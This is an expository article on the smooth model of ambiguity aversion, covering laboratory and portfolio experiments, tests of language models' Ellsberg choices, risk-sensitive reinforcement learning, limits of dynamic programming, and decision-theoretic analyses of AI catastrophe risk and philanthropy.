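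Their version has four types of ball, B1, B2, R1 and R2. Half the balls are B and half are R, but the split between 1s and 2s within each half is unknown, and the two splits are independent. One bet wins on B1, another wins on R1, and a mixed bet uses a coin toss to decide which of the two applies. As with Epstein's urns, someone with a concave φ prefers the mixed bet. An α-maxmin chooser is indifferent among the three bets for any α, because they have the same worst case and the same best case.

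The experimenters used only the order of the certainty equivalents of such bets, so they did not need to estimate φ or μ. They separately compared an ambiguous bet with one with known odds to identify which subjects were averse to ambiguity and which sought it. Among subjects sensitive to ambiguity, the smooth model's prediction had more support than α-maxmin's, and the difference was larger among the ambiguity averse. The result favours rules that take account of expected utilities between the extremes. The smooth model is one of several such rules, and the test cannot distinguish it from the others or measure the curvature of φ.

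### Portfolio choices

The richest data come from an experiment that Ahn, Choi, Gale and Kariv published in 2014. Each of 154 subjects divided a budget among three accounts in 50 rounds. A token in an account paid off only if that account's state occurred. One state had a known probability of one third, while the other two shared the remaining two thirds in an unknown proportion. Token prices changed at random from round to round. In *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), Dembo, Kariv and colleagues reanalysed these choices and compared them with those of 168 subjects who faced the same task knowing that all three states were equally likely.

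Such budgets can reproduce Ellsberg's paradox. Suppose someone buys more tokens in the known state than in a cheaper ambiguous one. This fits a single probability model only if the cheaper state has a probability below one third. If the prices of the two ambiguous accounts then swap and the person again favours the known state, the other ambiguous state must also have a probability below one third. But the two probabilities must add up to two thirds, so no single probability model fits both choices.

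Budgets also bring out the difference between smooth and kinked indifference curves. Holding equal amounts in the two ambiguous accounts removes all exposure to ambiguity. In the kinked form that Dembo and colleagues test, the value of a portfolio is

⅓ u(known) + ⅔ [w u(lower) + (1 − w) u(higher)],

where "lower" and "higher" are the smaller and larger of the two ambiguous holdings and w is the weight on the smaller. A weight of one half gives expected utility, and a larger one gives ambiguity aversion. With w = 0.6, the chooser holds equal amounts until one ambiguous account costs more than one and a half times as much as the other. A smooth chooser who holds some of both buys at least slightly more of the cheaper account at any difference in price. A strongly averse one may buy only a little more, though, and in noisy data that is hard to tell from a kink.

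Few people follow any theory exactly over 50 rounds, so Dembo and colleagues score how closely each subject's choices fit each theory. A score of 0.9 means that the choices fit the theory once the analyst shrinks every budget by 10%, which can be read as the share of money wasted through inconsistency. The tests do not assume a particular shape for u. The table gives the percentage of subjects whose score exceeds each level.

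| Theory | Above 0.85 | Above 0.90 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, three equally likely states | 53.9 | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| Any rule based on three equally likely states | 66.2 | 44.8 | 22.1 |
| Kinked form | 70.8 | 39.6 | 15.6 |
| Better of the last two for each subject | 74.0 | 50.0 | 23.4 |
| Upper limit for multiple-prior models | 83.1 | 68.2 | 38.3 |

The last row covers every rule that treats the two ambiguous states alike and never prefers a portfolio that must be worse given the known probabilities. These rules include both the kinked and the smooth forms.

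The table has no row for the smooth model because Dembo and colleagues did not test it. Once they fix w, the kinked form puts linear restrictions on the unknown values of u, which a computer can check. In the smooth form, φ acts on expected utilities, so the restrictions stay nonlinear in u even if φ and μ are fixed. The smooth model includes expected utility as a special case and lies within the multiple-prior class, so between 28.6% and 68.2% of subjects would score above 0.90. The kinked form's share is well below the top of that range, but these results do not show that a smooth φ would close the gap.

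The two forms are hard to rank because subjects differ. One subject, who held nearly equal amounts in the ambiguous accounts almost every time, scored 0.660 under expected utility and 0.852 under the kinked form, with an upper limit of 0.928. Another kept the two amounts close without equalising them, which looks more like smooth preferences. For this subject, the kinked form closed only about half of the gap between expected utility (0.801) and the upper limit (0.952). Across the sample, the kinked form described 42.9% of subjects better than any rule based on three equally likely states, and the reverse held for 44.8%.

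The ambiguity aversion in these data is mild. The best-fitting w was typically just above one half and nearly always below 0.65, although the analysis took the value nearest to expected utility when several fitted equally well. Values close to 1, which represent extreme pessimism, fitted badly on average. These results do not rule out maxmin, because w = 0.6 also describes a maxmin chooser who thinks each ambiguous state has a probability between 27% and 40%. Choices of this kind cannot show whether a chooser has a moderate attitude to ambiguity or considers only a narrow range of probabilities.

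The low scores for expected utility had a statistically indistinguishable distribution in the experiment with known risk and the one with ambiguity. People depart from expected utility about as much when they know all the odds, so a poor fit is not by itself a sign of ambiguity aversion. Under known risk, rules that respect the probabilities but drop expected utility improved the fit only modestly for most people, but under ambiguity, allowing multiple priors closed more than half of the distance from expected utility to perfect consistency for 80 of the 154 subjects. A more permissive class of rules always fits at least as well, so Dembo and colleagues also simulated subjects who used equal probabilities but made random errors. Allowing multiple priors improved the fit more for real subjects than for simulated ones, which suggests that the real subjects' departures from expected utility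 have the structure of ambiguity aversion.

Ahn and colleagues estimated smooth and kinked forms directly, assuming a particular family for u and, in the smooth case, a uniform μ. They could not reject expected utility for a majority of subjects. However, their method could misclassify inconsistent choices as an attitude to ambiguity. In their smooth form, the ambiguity parameter and the scale of utility appear only as a product, so the data cannot determine them separately.

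Subjects were paid for one round chosen at random, which may hide some ambiguity aversion. If a coin toss picks which of two decisions counts, someone who bets on red in one and black in the other has an even chance of winning, whatever is in the urn. Baillon, Halevy and Li tested this in an Ellsberg experiment in *Randomize at Your Own Risk* (2022). Dembo and colleagues report that random payment roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion in that experiment. Such hedging is much harder across 50 different budgets that subjects cannot see in advance. Halevy's 2007 experiment avoided the problem by paying for all four urns.

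### The shape of φ

Experiments that measure people's ambiguity aversion before and after raising their welfare give some information about φ. *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (Fabbri, Principi and Stanca, 2024) summarises one by Baillon and Placido (2019). Roughly 40% of subjects had constant absolute ambiguity aversion, meaning that a uniform gain in utility did not change their attitude. Another 40% or so became less averse as they became better off. Assuming constant aversion would give accurate predictions for most subjects only if one accepted errors of up to 10%.

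An exponential φ, the usual choice in applications, assumes that ambiguity aversion stays the same as welfare rises. An economist who fits it to people at a low level of welfare will therefore overstate how much many of them dislike ambiguity at a higher level.

Almost half of the subjects also had decreasing relative ambiguity aversion. In the smooth model, this means that −xφ″/φ′ falls as expected utility x rises. This ratio rises when φ is exponential and is always one half when φ is a square root, so neither form describes these subjects. A function such as φ(x) = x + 2√x does. The finding is stronger evidence against maxmin and α-maxmin, which make both absolute and relative aversion constant and have no φ to adjust. The smooth model can accommodate it, but this requires estimating another parameter.

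### Language models as subjects

Several groups have given language models similar choices. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and a bet on an unknown mix. Qwen3-4B strongly favoured the known odds even when the prompt was worded neutrally, and Tak and colleagues list near-complete ambiguity aversion among the main ways reasoning models differ from people. Qwen3-4B came close to maximising expected value when the prompt stated all the probabilities, so general caution about gambles does not explain its choice.

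The model's preference for the known urn also changed with its simulated mood. When the researchers added a vector associated with sadness to Qwen3-4B's internal activations, it chose the known urn less often, as sad people do. A prompt that induced sadness made it choose that urn more often. A φ fitted to the model's choices under one prompt may therefore not describe its choices under another.

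In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked older GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models six questions about preferences, including an Ellsberg question. Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers overall. Claude 3 Opus matched the majority of people on four of the six questions, and Claude 2 on one. Telling a model to act as a rational investor who maximises expected utility made its answers modestly more rational.

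Even a consistent choice of the known urn does not identify φ or μ. If μ is symmetric and leaves any doubt about the mix, every strictly concave φ favours the known urn, whether its curvature is slight or extreme. A linear φ also favours it if the chooser suspects that the unknown urn holds few winning balls. A language model might also have learned the usual answer from the many discussions of Ellsberg's example. Lowering the known odds until the language model switches would measure how much it discounts the unknown urn, but many pairs of φ and μ would fit the same switching point.

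Fitting a statistical model to many choices can reveal ambiguity attitude only if the model includes a parameter for it. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet menus drawn from 30 urn gambles with different degrees of ambiguity, and collected about 300 choices at each of five sampling temperatures (settings that control how random a model's output is). Helzner then estimated how closely the choices followed expected utility. For GPT-4o, the estimate fell from about 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5, which means that its choices became more random. The results for Claude were inconclusive.

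Helzner states that this design cannot detect ambiguity aversion. The analysis infers beliefs from the same choices, so it can represent an ambiguity-averse model as an expected-utility maximiser that assigns higher probabilities to bad outcomes in ambiguous gambles. If no such beliefs fit, it treats the remaining departures from expected utility as randomness.

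## Use in learning agents and in reasoning about AI risk

A designer can build an attitude to ambiguity into an agent instead of inferring one from the agent's choices. Researchers have done this in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent's policy assigns an action to each situation, and the agent's return is the total reward it collects.

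Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that does not know how its environment responds to its actions. It has several candidate models of the environment and a probability for each. In the notation used so far, they look for the policy with the highest value of

E_μ φ(E_π R),

where R is the return, π is a model of the environment and μ gives the models' probabilities. This is the smooth model's formula with utility equal to the return. Their φ is the exponential function described earlier, with β in place of −α. They do not cite the 2005 article, and they call the attitude sensitivity to epistemic risk, meaning risk that comes from ignorance of the environment.

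Applying a concave φ to the expected return under each model makes the agent avoid only policies whose expected return depends on which model is right. If φ were applied to the return itself, the objective would be E_μ E_π φ(R), which is ordinary expected utility. The agent would then avoid policies whose returns vary by chance, even in an environment it knew perfectly. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis think the first approach suits autonomous driving, where the system is nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information.

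One of their two algorithms adjusts the policy in small steps that raise the objective. Each step averages the changes that would improve the policy under each model, weighting each model π by μ(π)e^(−α·E_π R). These are the weights of the tilted prior, so an ambiguity-averse agent learns mostly from the models in which its current policy does badly.

The experiments give little evidence about whether this helps. In a grid where the agent had to reach a goal without falling into water, ambiguity-averse and ambiguity-neutral agents behaved almost identically. In a task about when to take up a financial option, the agent with α = 0.001 was overly cautious, while those with α = 0.01 and 0.1 behaved much like a neutral one. A larger α should produce more caution, so something other than ambiguity aversion probably caused the difference.

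### Ambiguity seeking as a way to explore

An ambiguity-averse agent may never find out that an unfamiliar action is good. Suppose an agent's beliefs about the action's expected return follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. With an exponential φ, the action is worth 1 − α/8, which is 0.75 to an averse agent with α = 2 and 1.25 to an ambiguity-seeking agent with α = −2. If a familiar action returns 1.1 for certain, the averse agent keeps taking it and learns nothing about the unfamiliar one, while the ambiguity-seeking agent tries the unfamiliar one.

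O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, uses a convex exponential function to encourage exploration, citing Eriksson and Dimitrakakis. The function leads the algorithm to add a bonus to the expected reward of uncertain actions. As the agent learns, it adjusts the size of the bonus to keep a bound on its expected regret low, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible policy. On DeepSea, a hard test of exploration, the algorithm outperformed deep-learning versions of two established methods.

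Expected regret is a plain average over the agent's beliefs, so the overall aim is ambiguity neutral. The bonus from the convex function stands in for the value of what the agent will learn, rather than expressing a taste for ambiguity. A fixed bonus can be too large. In Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's grid, regret grew as they made the agent more ambiguity seeking.

### The limits of dynamic programming

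Most planning methods in this field use Markov decision processes, models of repeated choice in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Dynamic programming solves them by computing each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) study when dynamic programming still works if the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities and isn't neutral toward that uncertainty.

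An agent's expected value depends on whether one unknown model stays fixed or nature redraws the model at every step. Suppose an agent earns 1 in each period until the process ends, and each period's reward counts half as much as the one before. The chance of continuing is X, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. If nature redraws X every period, the average value is 4/3 (about 1.333). If X is fixed, the average value is 2 ln 2 (about 1.386), because a high X helps in every period. Dynamic programming fails in the fixed case even for an ambiguity-neutral agent, since putting 1.386 into the one-step equation gives 1.347 instead of 1.386.

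Their main theorem covers rules that turn the expected returns under the various models into a single value. It assumes that this value depends only on the probability distribution of those returns, is not constant, and never falls when the return rises under every model. It also requires dynamic programming to work for all finite processes with discounted rewards in which the possible models form a convex set and the uncertainty about each state's transitions is independent of the others. Only the worst case and the best case meet these conditions when the model is fixed, and the average also meets them when the model is redrawn.

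A second theorem replaces the assumption about rising returns with a form of continuity, which the worst-case and best-case rules violate. No rule then satisfies all the assumptions when the model is fixed, and only the average does when the model is redrawn.

The smooth model's certainty equivalent satisfies the main theorem's assumptions for any increasing φ defined on all returns, so a strictly concave φ fails in both settings. According to the proof, this is because discounting shrinks future values, so halving all returns must halve the value the rule assigns. A state can also lead to two others with independent uncertainties, so the value of a sum of independent returns must equal the sum of their values.

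An exponential φ fails the first test. At α = 5, an even chance between a model with return 0 and one with return 1 is worth 0.137, and doubling the returns raises this only to 0.139. The square root, which is defined only for nonnegative returns, passes the first test but fails the second. Two independent prospects of this kind are worth 0.25 each but 0.73 together.

A designer who wants a concave φ therefore loses the standard algorithms and the guarantee that some policy based only on the current state is optimal. Giving up the concave φ would not always help, because with a fixed model, maximising the plain average is NP-hard even for two candidate models, which means that no efficient general method is known.

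Benyamine and colleagues suggest several ways around the problem. The agent can track more than the current state, such as the time or the reward so far. It can reapply the rule at each step, as Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's recursive model does, although the value then depends on when rewards arrive. Or it can improve the policy directly in small steps, as Eriksson and Dimitrakakis do, but it may miss the best policy if it searches only those that depend on the current state alone.

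Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents from AI alignment research, uses the worst case for a different reason. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent applies maxmin to that set. If the true environment fits a hypothesis the agent can learn, a sufficiently patient agent gets at least the utility the hypothesis guarantees. The theory also lets each distribution have a constant that is added to its expected utility. With these constants, the exponential smooth model for a fixed μ is also a worst-case rule, in which the distributions come from the tilted priors and the constants are the relative-entropy penalties.

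### AI risk under expected utility

Two of the best-known economic analyses of AI risk do not use the smooth model. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, maximises expected utility in a model where AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a yearly risk of human extinction. With logarithmic utility and a 1% risk, it is best to use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the risk is 2%, it is best to stop immediately. Jones chose these two risk figures for illustration and remarks that our uncertainty surely covers both.

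That makes the model a natural place to try the smooth formula. If the two rates get equal weight, an expected-utility chooser stops after about 7.5 years of use, a smooth chooser with φ = ln stops after about 6.7 years, and a maxmin chooser stops at once. The smooth chooser always accepts some use because a short period involves little ambiguity and, at the start, growth adds about 1.7% a year to utility, more than the average risk of 1.5%. The curvature of u can matter much more than the switch to φ = ln. In Jones's 1% case, raising the coefficient of risk aversion from 1 to 2 cuts the best period from 40 years to 4.5.

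*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) also uses expected utility. Its simulations draw the extinction risk from between 0 and 2% and vary how well spending reduces it. The best level of spending averages more than 8% of GDP, but each simulation finds the best level for someone who knows that simulation's parameters. Someone who doesn't know them faces a different problem, and it is unclear whether ambiguity aversion would lead them to spend more or less. Ambiguity aversion gives extra weight to cases where the risk is high, which favours spending more, but also to cases where the risk stays high because spending doesn't work, which favours spending less.

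Climate policy offers a partial precedent. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, mention smooth ambiguity aversion but use minimax regret, which picks the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best possible result. They compare policies across 100 models of the climate and economy. They average over uncertain parameters within each model, as the smooth formula does, but assign no probabilities to the models themselves.

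The selected policy reaches net zero emissions in 2050, almost thirty years before the policy that maximises average welfare with equal weights on the models. Peak warming under the selected policy ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C across the models, compared with 1.8 to 5°C across all the policies considered. The main reason is that emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little.

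It is harder to say how much of the thirty years comes from caution, because the policy with the lowest average regret also reaches zero in 2050. If regret is measured in units of welfare, average regret ranks policies in the same order as average welfare. The gap between the policy with the lowest average regret and the one with the highest average welfare must then come from something other than aversion, such as the units of regret or the range of policies compared.

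### An invented example

Suppose a developer must decide whether to deploy a powerful AI system. Two models seem equally credible. The chance of catastrophe is 2% under one and 38% under the other. Deployment has a utility of 1 if there is no catastrophe and 0 if there is, while delay has a certain utility of 0.77. These numbers, and those for the other options in the table, are invented.

| Option | 2% model | 38% model | Average | Value at α = 5 |
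|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.728 |
| Delay, with a sure result | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.770 |
| Delay, with an ambiguous result | 0.95 − 0.36 = 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.698 |
| Limited release | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |

Expected utility favours deployment over the sure delay. With an exponential φ, the developer switches from deploying to delaying near α = 1.9, and so delays at α = 5. The decision also depends on the form of φ. With a square-root φ, deployment is worth 0.790 and the developer deploys.

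But the value of delay is rarely certain. If the system is dangerous, delay gives time to repair it. If it is safe, delay may leave the world without protection against other dangers. In the third row, delay therefore has the same average as before, but its two possible values are now as far apart as those of deployment. An exponential φ subtracts the same amount from both averages, so the developer chooses deployment, which has the higher average, at every α. At α = 5, even a smaller spread would lead the developer to deploy. If delay were worth 0.63 under one model and 0.91 under the other, its certainty equivalent would be about 0.725, just below deployment's 0.728.

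The last row shows a limited release whose expected utility under each model is halfway between those of deployment and the ambiguous delay. Deployment is better under one model and delay is better under the other, so the limited release has the same expected utility under both. It ranks above both alternatives at α = 5 but below deployment under expected utility.

### Choosing the inputs

An outsider who sees the developer choose the sure delay cannot tell whether the reason is ambiguity aversion or a pessimistic belief. An ambiguity-neutral developer who gave the pessimistic model a weight of 60% would also delay, while an ambiguity-averse developer with α = 5 would deploy if that weight were below about 37%. People who disagree about a deployment may therefore disagree about the evidence, about how much ambiguity to tolerate, or both.

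Neither input has an obvious source. Jones's 2025 paper cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The spread of such answers shows how much experts disagree, but it doesn't give the probability that each is right. Laboratory estimates of α can't be used either, because α depends on the scale of utility, which in experiments covers only small prizes. Even if a company could measure its managers' φ, that alone wouldn't justify applying it to a risk that falls on everyone.

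A model that μ leaves out also has no effect on the formula's value, however large α is. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a central problem for advanced AI, because many of the possible harms have never been imagined. It proposes that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios while insurance underwriters independently estimate the probabilities and losses. US terrorism insurers already do something similar. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Repeating the process would add models to the list, though Carpenter and colleagues accept that the list would remain incomplete.

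One could instead reserve some probability for a catch-all model. Suppose the developer in the example puts 1% on a model in which deployment is certain to end in catastrophe and divides the rest equally between the original two. The average value of deployment falls only from 0.80 to 0.792, but its value at α = 5 falls from 0.728 to 0.665. A strongly ambiguity-averse chooser's decision can then depend on this model, which has almost no content, and on whether delay would do any better under it.

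### Outcomes or the difference one makes

A donor faces a similar choice between funding a near-term project, which adds 1 to the value of the world, and funding work to prevent a catastrophe that would destroy value of 100. Suppose the prevention work is certain to succeed, but the donor puts a weight of only 0.5% on the model in which the catastrophe would otherwise happen. The near-term project then has the higher average value, 100.5 against 100 for prevention. An ambiguity-averse donor with α = 0.05 values the near-term project at only about 90, and so funds prevention.

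Now suppose the catastrophe is certain without the prevention work, which has only a 2% chance of being effective. Prevention has a higher average than the near-term project, 2 against 1, but the same donor values it at 0.4 and funds the near-term project. Ambiguity aversion therefore does not consistently favour or oppose work on existential risk. Under α-maxmin, too, its effect depends on whether the doubt is about the need for the work or about its success.

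These calculations apply φ to the value of the world. An ambiguity-averse donor might instead apply it to the difference their own money makes. In the first case above, the near-term project makes a sure difference of 1, while prevention probably makes none, so this donor funds the near-term project, whereas one who applies φ to the value of the world funds prevention.

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that aversion of the second kind conflicts with benevolence. In one of their examples, two people each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one succeeds. Each person wants to be sure of making a difference, so each chooses the safe project. Together they save four lives and do some harm. If both had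 chosen the risky project, they would have been certain to save four lives and would have done no harm.

The example concerns known risks, but Greaves and colleagues hold that aversion to ambiguity about the difference one makes can undermine the common good in the same way. They do not call such preferences wrong, because morality may involve more than benevolence. The example also shows why other people's donations matter to a donor who cares about outcomes. A project that looks ambiguous alone may reduce the ambiguity of everyone's combined efforts.
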